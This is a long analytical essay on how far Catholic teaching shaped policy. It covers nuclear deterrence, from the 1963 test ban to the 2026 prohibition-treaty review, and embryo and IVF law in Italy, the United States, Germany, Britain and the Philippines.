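In a June 1982 letter to his parishioners, Archbishop James Hickey of Washington asked whether a country could make a threat that it could not legitimately carry out. White House staff kept the letter in a file now in the Reagan Library's *American Bishops on Nuclear Policy, 1982-1983 (3)* (2021). The argument against deterrence is that it is wrong to kill civilians on purpose, and also wrong to intend to, even if one hopes that the occasion never comes. A threat to destroy cities deters only if someone intends to carry it out, so deterrence by such threats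 is wrong. But a country that disarms alone might make a nuclear attack more likely, and so bring about the deaths that the rule against killing civilians exists to prevent.

American bishops wrote in 1976 that threatening civilian populations as part of deterrence was itself wrong. Three years later, Cardinal John Krol testified for them on the SALT II arms treaty and took a more lenient position. According to *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order* in Crisis Magazine, the bishops would tolerate possession of nuclear weapons as the lesser of two evils while negotiations moved toward ending deterrence. If that hope disappeared, the Church would almost certainly have to shift to "uncompromising condemnation" of both use and possession.

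John Paul II told the United Nations in June 1982 that deterrence based on balance could still be morally acceptable as a step toward disarmament. *The Challenge of Peace*, the American bishops' letter of May 1983, built on his statement and gave deterrence "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". Under its conditions, a country could keep nuclear weapons only to stop others from using theirs. It could not seek superiority or plan to fight a prolonged nuclear war, and it had to work toward disarmament. Six months later the French bishops, whose country had its own nuclear arsenal, approved a letter that was more accepting of deterrence. They argued that threatening to use a weapon is not the same as using it.

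Pope Francis went further in a speech at the Vatican in November 2017. He cited the catastrophic effects that any use of nuclear weapons would have on people and the environment, as well as the risk of an accidental detonation, and said that the threat of using them and "their very possession" deserved firm condemnation. He repeated this judgment in a later message (Vatican, 2022) and asked how anyone could imagine pushing the button.

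Francis's speech looks like a break with John Paul II, but it also fits what Krol said in 1979. The Church had accepted deterrence on condition that disarmament was under way, and by 2017 it was not. Love (2026), in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, explains the change differently, arguing that the 1983 letter was lower-level teaching and is now outdated. Love, who advises the Holy See's mission to the United Nations, is right about the letter's rank. But a papal speech does not rank high either, so encyclicals are a firmer basis for the change. Love finds the condemnation of possession in Francis's *Fratelli Tutti* (2020) and sees no difference between Francis and Leo XIV, whose *Magnifica Humanitas* calls the idea that security requires nuclear deterrence an "erroneous belief".

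### *Pacem in Terris* and the 1963 test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, the first formal agreement to control nuclear arms, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Fahey (2024), in *Pacem in Terris historical context and the call for global governance*, makes a strong claim for Pope John XXIII's part in it. In this account, the pope offered to mediate the Cuban missile crisis, and Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted, then ended the crisis and negotiated the treaty.

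The pope did intervene in the crisis. Soviet and American private citizens were meeting at the time in Andover, Massachusetts, and one of them was Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review* and a leading campaigner against nuclear tests. Cousins told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that the pope asked the group to find out whether both sides would welcome a statement proposing that Soviet ships turn back and that the United States lift its blockade. Khrushchev said yes, and Kennedy sent his thanks. But the two leaders settled on different terms: Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba in return for an American promise not to invade and a private assurance about American missiles in Turkey. The governments had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, four years before the crisis.

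The Vatican mattered more in the months that followed, because it gave Cousins a reason to visit Moscow. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, which Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote after hearing Cousins's report, the Vatican had invited him to ask Khrushchev certain questions. It also wanted to complain that Soviet propaganda had distorted its statements during the crisis, and it sought the release of Josyf Slipyj, the imprisoned head of the Ukrainian Catholic Church, whom Khrushchev freed early in 1963. The message about nuclear tests came from Kennedy. Wittner's *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963* describes how Cousins called on the president before leaving and offered to carry a message. Kennedy asked him to persuade Khrushchev that a test ban was a good way to improve relations.

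Cousins met with Khrushchev for more than three hours in December 1962. Five days later Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter devoted entirely to the test ban. The talks then stalled over inspections. Instruments of the time could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. Khrushchev believed that Kennedy would accept two to four visits a year, and he had persuaded his colleagues to allow three. When the Americans asked for more, he felt cheated.

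Cousins went back in April 1963 at Kennedy's urging. Rusk had told him to travel strictly as a private citizen, according to the National Security Archive's *April 5, 1963 Conversation between Secretary of State Dean Rusk* and the Kennedys. After six hours Khrushchev accepted that the dispute was "an honest misunderstanding" and said Kennedy should make the next move. Cousins then proposed a major speech on peace and supplied a draft. Kennedy gave the speech at American University on 10 June. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on it, Khrushchev called it the "best statement made by any President since Roosevelt".

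On the April trip Cousins also delivered a copy of *Pacem in Terris* as a gift from the pope. Khrushchev signed its title page, and the copy is now in the Online Archive of California's *Cousins (Norman) papers, 1924-1994*. That month Kennedy told an audience at Boston College that as a Catholic he was proud of the encyclical and as an American he had learned from it. Both the encyclical and the June speech urged people to distinguish a system of ideas from the people who live under it. Cousins admired the pope and drafted part of the speech, so he may have brought some of this thinking from the encyclical into the speech. But he had been calling for an end to nuclear tests since the 1950s, and before the encyclical appeared he had made his first trip and Khrushchev had offered inspections.

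Other pressures also favored a treaty. Fallout had frightened the public for years, and the Soviet Union was quarreling openly with China. In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, sent Khrushchev a joint letter, printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, that proposed a procedure for reaching agreement. Macmillan had been pressing for this for weeks. The negotiators in Moscow left underground tests out of the treaty to avoid the dispute over inspections that Cousins had worked on, and the United States tested more weapons after 1963 than it had before.

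Using secret White House recordings, Pietrobon (2016) concluded in *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy* that Cousins played a small part in the whole effort but stepped in at a pivotal moment. That seems right, and the Vatican deserves a share of the credit for getting him to Moscow. In *The improbable triumvirate*, Cousins (1971) gave the Vatican much more credit, attributing the new hopefulness of 1963 largely to Kennedy, Khrushchev and the pope, though as their messenger he was hardly a neutral judge. There is little evidence that the encyclical itself had an effect. The Holy See helped as an intermediary that both sides found useful, which is closer to Grzymala-Busse's idea of access than to persuasion by teaching.

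### The making of *The Challenge of Peace*

After their November 1980 meeting, the American bishops appointed a committee led by Archbishop Joseph Bernardin. Its members included Thomas Gumbleton, the president of the Catholic peace group Pax Christi USA, and John O'Connor, a former chief of Navy chaplains. Time's *Bishops and the Bomb* reported that the committee held 14 hearings and heard 36 witnesses, among them Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and his predecessor, Harold Brown.

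Reagan's staff began lobbying as soon as the bishops' first draft leaked in June 1982. William Clark, the national security adviser and a Catholic, wrote to prominent fellow Catholics asking them to press the administration's views on the bishops. In July his staff drafted a letter for him to send to Clare Boothe Luce, the writer and former ambassador, who had asked for comments on the draft, according to a memo in the Reagan Library. In November, while the bishops were debating the second draft, Clark sent them a seven-page letter, summarized in Christianity Today's *The Bishops Debate the Bomb*. He agreed with much of what they wrote but was "especially troubled" by the draft's treatment of American policy, Time reported. Officials feared that the draft would strengthen calls for the United States to disarm alone and weaken the American position in arms talks.

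The State Department welcomed the third draft of the bishops' letter when it appeared in April 1983. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *US welcomes a change in bishops' A-arms letter*, a spokesman said the draft distinguished more clearly between universal principles and their application, and noted the Soviet Union's global ambitions and human rights record. The administration was not solely responsible for these changes, since European bishops and Vatican officials had asked for the same distinction between principles and applications at the January meeting in Rome. The drafters had also softened a call to "halt" the testing, production and deployment of new weapons to "curb". In May, the full conference debated the letter in Chicago, restored "halt" and approved the letter by 238 votes to 9.

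The administration and the bishops lobbied each other. In January 1983 Clark assured Bernardin in writing that the United States "does not target the Soviet civilian population as such", and the bishops quoted him in the letter. This put on record a moral constraint that the government said it accepted. But the bishops added that American planners had identified 60 military targets in Moscow alone, so a strike on those targets would kill most of the city's residents even if it was not aimed at them. Clark's statement described existing policy, and nobody has shown that planners removed a target because of the bishops.

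### Whether any weapons decision changed

| What the bishops asked for in 1983 | What the United States did |
| --- | --- |
| No first use of nuclear weapons | Never adopted the policy |
| A halt to new nuclear weapons systems | Deployed the Pershing II from 1983, the MX from 1986 and the Trident II from 1990 |
| Deep cuts in both superpowers' arsenals | Signed treaties with Moscow in 1987 and 1991 |
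| A ban on all nuclear tests | Stopped testing in 1992 and signed a treaty in 1996, which the Senate rejected in 1999 |
| Removal of short-range weapons | Withdrew most of them in 1991 |

Presidents eventually met three of the five requests at least in part, but only after Mikhail Gorbachev had transformed Soviet policy or the Cold War had ended. The 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, as Reagan had proposed in November 1981, before the bishops produced a draft. In 1989 the theologian David Hollenbach, who had defended the letter, found it "already dated" because events under Gorbachev had moved so fast, according to Crisis Magazine's *Ten Years After the Bishops Again on War and Peace*.

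On 4 May 1983, the day after the bishops voted, the House of Representatives passed a resolution for a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons by 278 to 149. The House had rejected a freeze resolution by two votes the previous August, but Democrats had gained 26 seats since then. The 1983 resolution did not bind the president, and the Senate never passed it. Three weeks later the House released money for the MX, a ten-warhead missile. The bishops had warned about missiles of this kind because an enemy might be tempted to destroy them before they were launched. Congress later limited the MX to 50 missiles, half of what Reagan wanted, largely because of the same worry. Many defense experts shared that worry, so it is hard to isolate the bishops' influence on the decision.

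The bishops helped change how the administration talked. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* uses White House files to show how seriously officials took the freeze campaign, of which Catholic bishops were a respectable part. Clark wrote in April 1982 that the freeze "may be the most important national security opportunity and challenge" of the administration. Another aide advised against deriding supporters, because their beliefs might have moral roots. That month Reagan declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The bishops had not yet finished their first draft, though several of them, including Hickey, already supported a freeze.

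In Maar's account, Reagan then took the initiative back from the antinuclear campaign by announcing a missile defense program in March 1983. If so, the pressure helped produce a new military program as well as gentler language. The lobbying shows that officials feared the bishops' effect on voters, but not that they let the bishops influence their choice of weapons. Polls from those years can be used to test the effect on voters. Clark and several other senior officials were Catholic, and they used their standing in the Church mainly to change the letter.

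### What the critics said

Archbishop Philip Hannan of New Orleans, who had served with American paratroopers in the Second World War, wanted the bishops to scrap the draft. He told them, "You don't know what you're talking about," according to *Catholic Bishops Plunge Into Politics*, a hostile column from the time. The column also criticized the bishops for relying on McGeorge Bundy and Paul Warnke, who had served Democratic presidents. The complaint has some merit, because Bundy and three other former officials had called for a no-first-use policy in 1982, and the bishops' position was close to theirs. But it also means that the bishops were siding with one group of experts against another. The bishops replied that experts can estimate what a weapon will do, but have no special authority on whether it is right to threaten civilians with it. They had also left Catholics free to dispute their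 specific recommendations.

Defenders of deterrence argued that it had kept the peace. A critic of the second draft pointed out, in an essay later republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2023), that the bishops never explained why arms control would succeed when it had failed in the past. If the present arrangement works, however dangerously, people who want to leave it must show that the alternative is feasible. George Weigel wrote in Denver Catholic that Reagan understood better than many churchmen that the danger would end through the collapse of communism.

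The bishops conceded that deterrence had brought "peace of a sort", but that peace does not show that the risk of nuclear war was low. If the risk had been 1 percent in every year since 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested a bomb, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would be about 46 percent (0.99 multiplied by itself 77 times). The record is therefore compatible with a risk that would make war more likely than not over the next century. It is also compatible with a much smaller risk, so it does not settle whether the critics of deterrence are right.

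Time has both strengthened and weakened the burden-of-proof argument. The Holy See (2025) argues that deterrence "exacerbates mistrust" and makes disarmament ever harder, and the nuclear-armed states' failure to disarm since the 1990s is consistent with that. But the same failure supports critics' doubt that the Church's alternative is feasible. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which had given up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s, made many governments more reluctant to try that alternative.

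### The treaty that bans the weapons

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its members to develop, test, possess, host, use or threaten to use them. A United Nations conference adopted it on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, and it took effect on 22 January 2021. Catholic bishops celebrated that day by saying that the weapons were "finally illegal", as Light of Truth reported, though the treaty binds only the states that have joined it.

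The Holy See had a vote in the treaty negotiations, although it is normally only an observer at the United Nations, and it was among the first three to ratify. It had argued for abolition in a paper for a 2014 conference in Vienna, one of three meetings on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons that led to the treaty. But governments such as Austria, Mexico, Ireland and South Africa did the main work, along with the Red Cross and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the Nobel Peace Prize for its part. They would very probably have produced a treaty without the Vatican. Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons four months after negotiators adopted the treaty, so on this point the treaty came before the pope's explicit teaching.

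By September 2025 the treaty had 94 signatories and 73 full members, according to the National Catholic Reporter. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and neither has any member of NATO, which relies on nuclear deterrence. Several NATO members have a large Catholic population or heritage, including Poland, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Belgium and France. By most accounts, Italy and Belgium host American nuclear bombs.

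Besides the Holy See, the treaty's European members are Austria, Ireland, Malta and San Marino, all historically Catholic and outside NATO. Sweden and Switzerland voted for the text in 2017 but declined to sign it. Catholic culture may therefore make a country more likely to join if it does not depend on nuclear weapons for its defense. But the sample is tiny, and Austria and Ireland have their own traditions of neutrality and disarmament diplomacy. Catholicism does not explain why Kazakhstan, Bangladesh and Thailand joined. Among Catholic countries, alliance membership predicts whether they join much better than papal statements do.

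### Where things stood at the end of 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. In May the Holy See (2026) again called on all states to join the prohibition treaty. Love reported that summer that no nuclear-armed state was negotiating disarmament.

The prohibition treaty's members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reported that they adopted a declaration challenging "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies". That language is close to Leo XIV's, but the states that rely on deterrence were not there to agree to it. The members also approved a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances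 victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

A leading Vatican diplomat has said that the treaty's significance "cannot be overstated" (Catholic Culture, *Vatican diplomat hails importance of Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*). Leo XIV was more cautious, writing in paragraph 194 of *Magnifica Humanitas* that the treaty "risks remaining largely symbolic". Supporters hope that it will gradually make nuclear weapons shameful, as the 1997 convention did with landmines, which many armies had thought indispensable. But in 2025 Poland and Lithuania, both mostly Catholic countries that border Russian territory, gave notice that they were leaving that convention.

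## Embryo research and assisted reproduction: where the Church shaped the law

The Church did not have to argue against the military on this subject, because no government depended on human embryos for its security. It was also early, since hardly any country had a law on in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize eggs outside the body, when the first baby conceived this way was born in England in 1978. On factory labor, by contrast, Leo XIII wrote decades after the first statutes.

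### What the Vatican asked legislators to do

In *Donum Vitae* (*Respect for Human Life*, 1987), the Vatican's Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith held that a human being must be treated as a person from conception. It objected to IVF because clinics routinely created more embryos than they transferred to the womb, and destroyed or froze the rest. It also objected to IVF when no embryo died, because a technician's work replaced the sexual act of husband and wife. The objection about destroyed embryos can persuade people who reject the Church's teaching on marriage, but the second objection rarely does, and most of the legislation that followed reflects this difference.

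The Congregation did not trust researchers to regulate themselves. It wanted the law to punish deliberate violations of the embryo's rights and to forbid experiments on embryos, embryo banks, surrogate motherhood, insemination after the husband's death, and donated eggs or sperm. It called IVF wrong even for a married couple using their own eggs and sperm, but did not name this among the practices that states must prohibit. It said, however, that governments could not approve procedures that exposed embryos to grave risks, which covered most IVF as clinics practiced it. Where civil law already permitted these practices, Catholics were to work to reverse it and to support conscientious objectors, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vatican Condemns Human Artificial Reproduction* reported at the time.

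The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith extended the teaching to newer techniques in a successor document, *Dignitas Personae* (2008). It rejected testing embryos for disease before transfer. It also rejected freezing them, and saw no acceptable solution for the many thousands already frozen. It judged cloning for medical research even worse than cloning to produce a baby, because the researcher creates an embryo in order to destroy it. Scientists were to refuse cells taken from destroyed embryos, even if they had no part in destroying them. Quoting John Paul II, the Congregation compared embryos to the workers whose rights the Church had defended a century earlier, and so presented this teaching as a continuation of *Rerum Novarum*.

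### Italy's law of 2004

Italy had no statute on assisted reproduction in the 1990s, partly because Catholic members of parliament blocked the bills. Many of them thought that regulating an immoral practice would amount to approving it. Grzymala-Busse notes that blocking the bills backfired, because doctors could do as they liked and some implanted embryos in women past menopause.

In February 2004 Italy's center-right government passed Law 40 with the help of some Catholics in the opposition. The law limited treatment to infertile opposite-sex couples who were married or living together. Doctors could create no more than three embryos at a time, had to transfer them all at once, and could not freeze any. The law also banned donated eggs and sperm, surrogacy, cloning, the selection of embryos, and research that harmed them. Montanari Vergallo, Marinelli and colleagues (2025) judged in *20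 Years Since the Enactment of Italian Law No. 40/2004* that the law followed Catholic ethics closely.

But the law did permit IVF, including for unmarried couples. Cardinal Camillo Ruini, the president of the Italian bishops' conference, said in January 2005 that the law did not match the Church's moral teaching but safeguarded some essential principles, according to l'Unità's *Legge 40 e referendum* (2006). After the referendum, the Jesuit journal La Civiltà Cattolica argued similarly in *Dopo i referendum sulla procreazione* that this was not a Catholic law but the good that was possible for now. John Paul II had already allowed for such compromises in 1995, when he wrote that a legislator known to oppose abortion could vote for a bill that only limited it.

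With the Christian Democrats gone, the bishops began approaching individual members of parliament in every party, which was new for Italy. Public confidence in the Church rose from 57 percent in 1999 to 75 percent in 2005. Grzymala-Busse treats the law as the Church's one major modern policy success in Italy. Her main theory does not predict this success, because she classifies Italy as a country where the Church never gained institutional access.

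### The referendum of June 2005

Opponents of the law collected signatures for a referendum. *The New Italian Guidelines for Assisted Reproduction Technologies (ART)* recounts that the Constitutional Court rejected a vote on repealing the whole law but allowed four questions on parts of it. The questions concerned embryo research, the limits on treatment, the rights of the embryo, and donated eggs and sperm.

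An Italian referendum can repeal a law only if more than half of all eligible voters take part. If 30 percent of the electorate never votes in referendums, opponents of a repeal who go to the polls have to outnumber its supporters among the other 70 percent. If the opponents stay home instead, they need to make up only 20 percent of the electorate, and the repeal fails however the rest vote. Its supporters would then have to turn out about 71 percent of everyone who ever votes in referendums.

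In March Ruini named abstention as one option, and the bishops soon adopted it. Benedict XVI, who had been pope for six weeks, backed them at their assembly on 30 May, according to Agenzia SIR's *Life has won*. A committee called Science & Life, which included nonbelievers, campaigned for abstention, and the 150 local Catholic weeklies covered the subject for months. openDemocracy's *Who rules Italy?* (2005) reported billboards that read "Life cannot be put to a vote: don't vote." Politicians split within their own parties. Francesco Rutelli, a leader of the center-left, recommended abstention, while Gianfranco Fini, the foreign minister and leader of a right-wing party, said he would vote yes on three of the four questions.

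Turnout was 25.7 percent, about half of what the repeal needed. Between 77 and 89 percent of those who voted wanted to change the law. On embryo research, 88 percent of voters supported the change, equal to about 23 percent of the Italian electorate.

Whether the bishops caused this is less clear than either side assumed. *Referendum e iniziativa popolare* (Giammusso and Catalucci, 2009), a dossier from the Senate's research service, gives official figures that allow a comparison with other votes.

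| Date | Subject | Turnout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1974 | Divorce | 87.7% |
| 1981 | Abortion | 79.4% |
| 1995 | Union rights, television and other matters | 57–58% |
| 1997 | Seven questions, including hunting | about 30% |
| 1999 | Voting system | 49.6% |
| 2000 | Seven questions, including dismissals | about 32% |
| 2003 | Reinstatement of dismissed workers, and easements | about 25.5% |
| 2005 | Assisted reproduction | 25.7% |
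| 2009 | Voting system | 23–24% |

Turnout in 2005 was almost the same as in 2003, when the bishops ran no campaign but many party leaders advised people to stay home. Carlo Flamigni, a gynecologist who opposed the law, wrote in l'Unità that quorums had been failing for years. A question about embryos might have drawn more people than one about easements, so the bishops probably lowered turnout. But their campaign decided the outcome only if more than half of eligible voters would otherwise have voted, and no referendum to repeal a law drew that many between 1995 and 2011.

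openDemocracy also mentioned surveys suggesting that the abstention campaign had influenced more than a third of the electorate. Even if that is right, the law might have survived an ordinary vote. If a third of the electorate had turned out and voted no, turnout would have reached 59 percent, and about 36 percent of the electorate would have opposed the change on research, against 23 percent in favor.

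In 1974 and 1981 the Church's side had asked Italians to turn out and vote against divorce and abortion, and had won 41 percent and 32 percent of the vote. In 2005 it needed them only to abstain. The economist Michele Salvati told l'Unità (2005) that this was a Pyrrhic victory, because a Church that appeals to conscience had won through indifference. Meneghini reported that a survey that year for the Waldensian Church, a small Protestant body, found more and more Italians, most of them Catholics, stressing individual responsibility in ethical matters. Italian law had therefore moved ahead of public agreement, or at least without it.

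### What the judges removed

Some patients challenged the Italian law in court, and others left the country for treatment. *A comparison of assisted human reproduction (AHR) regulation in Ireland* reports more than 30 legal challenges. In a survey cited in *Cross-border reproductive healthcare attitudes and behaviours among women living in Florence, Italy*, 70 percent of Italians who went abroad for treatment gave the legal limits and the quality of care as their reasons.

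| Rule in the 2004 law | What became of it | Years in force by 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No more than three embryos, all transferred at once | Constitutional Court struck it down in 2009 | 5 |
| No donated eggs or sperm | Court struck it down in 2014 for couples with irreversible infertility | 10 |
| No treatment for fertile couples who carry a serious genetic disease | Court struck it down in 2015 | 11 |
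| Criminal penalties for selecting embryos | Court removed them in 2015 where the aim is to avoid such a disease | 11 |
| No research that harms embryos | Court left it to Parliament in 2016 | 22 |
| No treatment for single women or same-sex couples | Court upheld it in 2019 and 2025 | 22 |
| No surrogacy | Parliament extended it in 2024 to Italians who go abroad | 22 |

The judges objected that the 2004 law protected the embryo regardless of the harm to the woman, though they did not deny that the embryo has value. Under the three-embryo rule, doctors could not keep spare embryos, so a woman whose treatment failed had to go through hormone injections again. The ruling on genetic disease relied on Italy's 1978 abortion law, which the Church had failed to overturn in 1981. Because that law allowed a woman to end a pregnancy over a serious illness in the fetus, it made little sense to forbid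 her doctor to find the illness before the pregnancy began. The European Court of Human Rights had reached a similar conclusion in 2012.

Grzymala-Busse observes that judges need a church's support less than politicians do, because they do not depend on it to stay in office. The Italian record fits this well. Riezzo, Neri and colleagues wrote in *Italian law on medically assisted reproduction* (2016) that "little remains of law 40/2004". The law was meant to prevent embryo freezing, but the practice became routine. In 2023 clinics froze 61,212 embryos, about 61 percent of those fit for transfer, according to Montanari Vergallo and colleagues.

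Riezzo and colleagues slightly overstated their case, though, because the ban on embryo research survives. Flamigni did point out in l'Unità that Italian scientists may import embryonic stem cells produced abroad. In *Judgment No 69 Year 2025* (2025), the Italian Constitutional Court found that Parliament could extend fertility treatment to single women but did not have to. In a separate ruling that year, described in the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Italian Constitutional Court recognizes the right to double maternity*, the court recognized both women as mothers when a female couple has a child through treatment abroad. Access was still unresolved in July 2026, when Sulpizi argued in *The Possibility for Same-Sex Couples and Single Individuals* (2026) that both Parliament and the judges had a part in settling it.

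### The United States: withholding money

Americans who opposed embryo research got Congress to withhold federal money for it, which needed much less agreement than the national ban they never won. In 1994 a government panel recommended funding some embryo research, and President Bill Clinton refused to pay for creating embryos for that purpose. The following year two Republican congressmen, Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker, attached a broader prohibition to the health department's budget. It became law in January 1996, and Congress has renewed it every year since. It bars the department from paying for research in which scientists create, destroy or endanger human embryos.

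Privately funded scientists first grew human embryonic stem cells in 1998. These cells can develop into any tissue, but obtaining them destroyed the embryo. Government lawyers concluded that the rider did not cover later work on the cells, and the Clinton administration prepared to fund it. In July 2001 John Paul II urged President George W. Bush to reject such research. On 9 August Bush allowed federal money only for cell lines that already existed, so that it would not reward the destruction of more embryos. Twenty-one of these lines proved usable. The bishops' conference called even this limited funding morally unacceptable.

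Bush was a Methodist with many evangelical supporters, and the bishops had lobbied alongside evangelical and anti-abortion groups, so nobody can separate the pope's influence from theirs. The policy was also stricter than public opinion. Gallup found throughout the following years that more than half of Americans thought stem cell research morally acceptable, and in 2004 Californians voted to spend $3 billion of state money on it. President Barack Obama reversed Bush's decision in March 2009, after seven and a half years. The 1995 rider stayed in force, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that it did not conflict with Obama's policy. Scientists can now use federal money to study embryonic stem cells but not to derive them from embryos.

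The Church's opposition to IVF itself has had far less success. Silber Mohamed (2018) found that religiosity, income and ideology strongly influence whether Americans see questions about embryos in moral terms. In 2024 Alabama's Supreme Court treated frozen embryos as children under state law, and clinics suspended treatment. Although Alabama is one of the most conservative states in the country, legislators of both parties quickly protected the clinics from lawsuits and prosecution, according to PRRI's *Embryo Personhood’s IVF Problem*. Ms. Magazine's critical article *Trump’s IVF Walkback Opens the Door to a Catholic ‘Alternative’* (2025) reported that the bishops and allies such as the Heritage Foundation now promote "restorative" treatment of the causes of infertility as an alternative to IVF. *Dignitas Personae* had approved such treatment, including surgery for endometriosis and for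 blocked fallopian tubes.

### Germany and Britain in the same year

Germany's Embryo Protection Act of December 1990 comes closer to *Donum Vitae* than most laws in Catholic countries. A doctor who fertilizes an egg for any purpose except a pregnancy in the woman it came from can go to prison. The act also bans cloning and limits each treatment cycle to three embryos. But it permits IVF, and it matches the Vatican's position only where other Germans had their own reasons to support it. Nazi doctors had experimented on prisoners and sterilized hundreds of thousands of people, and the constitution of 1949 opens by declaring human dignity inviolable. Many feminists and Greens distrusted reproductive medicine. The Protestant churches had also warned against embryo research, and in 1989 they issued a joint statement with the Catholic bishops on the protection of life.

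The German churches had regular access to government, since ministries consult them on bills and they run a large share of the country's hospitals. They had the most influence when they agreed with each other. In 2008 the Bundestag considered letting scientists import newer embryonic stem cells. The Catholic bishops opposed it, but the head of the Protestant church, Wolfgang Huber, accepted a one-time change. So did the research minister, Annette Schavan, a Catholic who had studied theology, and the change passed. Parliament also allowed limited embryo testing in 2011, but the core of the 1990 act has lasted more than three decades.

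Britain took the opposite approach within weeks of the German act. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act lets scientists with a license experiment on embryos for up to 14 days. A ban had once looked more likely. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to stop embryo research, but opponents blocked it by prolonging the debate until time ran out. Scientists spent the next five years making their case, and in April 1990 members of parliament supported research by 364 to 193. Catholic bishops opposed the law throughout, but they had no seats in Parliament. The Church of England had 26 bishops in the House of Lords, but this did not help the Catholic position because the church's leaders did not share it. John Habgood, the archbishop of York and a former physiologist, spoke in favor of research. In 2008 the Commons rejected a ban on embryos that combine human and animal material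 by 336 to 176, despite a vigorous campaign by Catholic bishops.

### The Philippines: a veto that ran out

The Philippine case is mainly about contraception, but it also concerns embryos. In 1986 Cardinal Jaime Sin of Manila helped bring down the dictator Ferdinand Marcos by calling crowds into the streets, and Corazon Aquino became president. A bishop, a priest and a nun sat on the commission that wrote her new constitution, which requires the state to protect "the life of the unborn from conception". This is the clearest case here of institutional access, because a fragile new government needed the Church and the Church took part in the drafting.

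Reformers' bills for public funding of contraception failed repeatedly from the late 1990s. Chow (2011), in *Religion, Politics and Sex*, attributed these failures to an informal Church veto on matters of sexual morality. He also argued that the bishops felt threatened by international norms on reproductive health and so presented opposition to contraception as essential to being Catholic. This framing mobilized believers but made compromise look like betrayal, and it sidelined Catholic theologians who thought the Church could tolerate a national policy. The Italian bishops, by contrast, had defended a law they considered flawed.

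Polls had shown large majorities for a reproductive health law for years before the Philippine Congress passed one in December 2012. The House approved it on the decisive reading by 113 votes to 104. President Benigno Aquino III, Corazon Aquino's son, had pushed for the law and signed it. His government was popular and secure enough that the bishops' opposition could not endanger it, as it might have endangered his mother's. The veto had delayed the law by more than a decade.

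The Church's allies then challenged the law in the Supreme Court, which suspended it in 2013. In 2014 the court upheld most of the law but struck out several provisions, including penalties for health workers who refuse on religious grounds to refer patients elsewhere. The law bans drugs that stop a fertilized egg from implanting in the womb, in keeping with the constitution. The 1987 clause has therefore limited legislators for almost forty years, and still does now that the bishops can no longer stop a bill.

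### The United Nations declaration on cloning

*Donum Vitae* condemned human cloning in 1987, nine years before the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. After Dolly, nearly every government opposed cloning to produce a baby, whatever its religion. In 2001, France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against it.

The Holy See wanted the treaty to cover cloning for research as well. It had no vote, so it depended on states that shared its view, above all the United States and Costa Rica, which proposed a total ban. Britain, Belgium and others would not give up research cloning. In November 2003 a committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter. Italy then suggested a declaration in place of a treaty, and the General Assembly adopted one on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all human cloning that is incompatible with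 human dignity and the protection of human life.

The declaration is not binding, and Britain announced that its research would continue. If the Holy See and its allies had accepted the narrower French and German text, a binding ban on cloning babies might well have been possible. But by their own reasoning, this would have been a bad compromise, because it would have implied that researchers could clone embryos as long as they destroyed them.

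### Access or numbers

| Place | Catholics | Grzymala-Busse's score for church influence, out of 10 | Main route on embryos | Public agreement | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philippines | About 80% | 9 | A share in writing the constitution, then a veto | Against the veto by 2012 | Constitutional clause since 1987; veto until 2012 |
| Italy | Over 90% in name | 4 | Lobbying members of every party, then a boycott | Lacking in 2004 | Most limits on couples 5 to 11 years; research ban still in force |
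| United States | About a quarter | 7 | Lobbying with evangelicals | Divided, then against | Rider since 1996; Bush's limits 7½ years |
| Germany | About a third | 4 (West Germany) | Consultation, with the Protestant churches | Broad in 1990 | Core still in force |
| Britain | Under a tenth | 1 | Public campaigning | Against by 1990 | No restriction won |

A country's share of Catholics explains little about how strict its law is. Italy had the largest Catholic share and lost most of its restrictions on patients within eleven years, while Germany, about one-third Catholic, has kept a stricter law on creating embryos since 1990. The scores cover more than embryos and include all churches, which helps explain why the United States ranks so high.

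Access is a better explanation, particularly in the Philippines, where it accounts for both the lasting constitutional clause and the Church's defeat in 2012. But access mostly gave bishops the power to stop laws, and on assisted reproduction that often left clinics unregulated. Poland, where the Church has strong access, had no statute on IVF until 2015, when parliament passed one over the bishops' objections. Hennig, in *Discursive Strategies of Catholic Churches in Assisted Reproduction Technology (ART) Regulation*, found that bishops in Poland and Spain intervened but did not prevent permissive rules in the long run. A church needs a majority to vote for a ban, and in Italy, Germany and the United States the votes came from coalitions that included many people who were not following the bishops.

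Access is also hard to define. A looser definition would include Ruini's direct dealings with party leaders in 2004 and 2005, and Italy would then support the theory instead of being an exception to it. But if any successful lobbying counts as access, no case could contradict the theory. On Grzymala-Busse's own stricter coding, access better explains who could block legislation than who could pass it. The restrictions that lasted longest mostly had support beyond the Church, as in Germany, or were hard for a majority to remove, as with the Philippine constitution.

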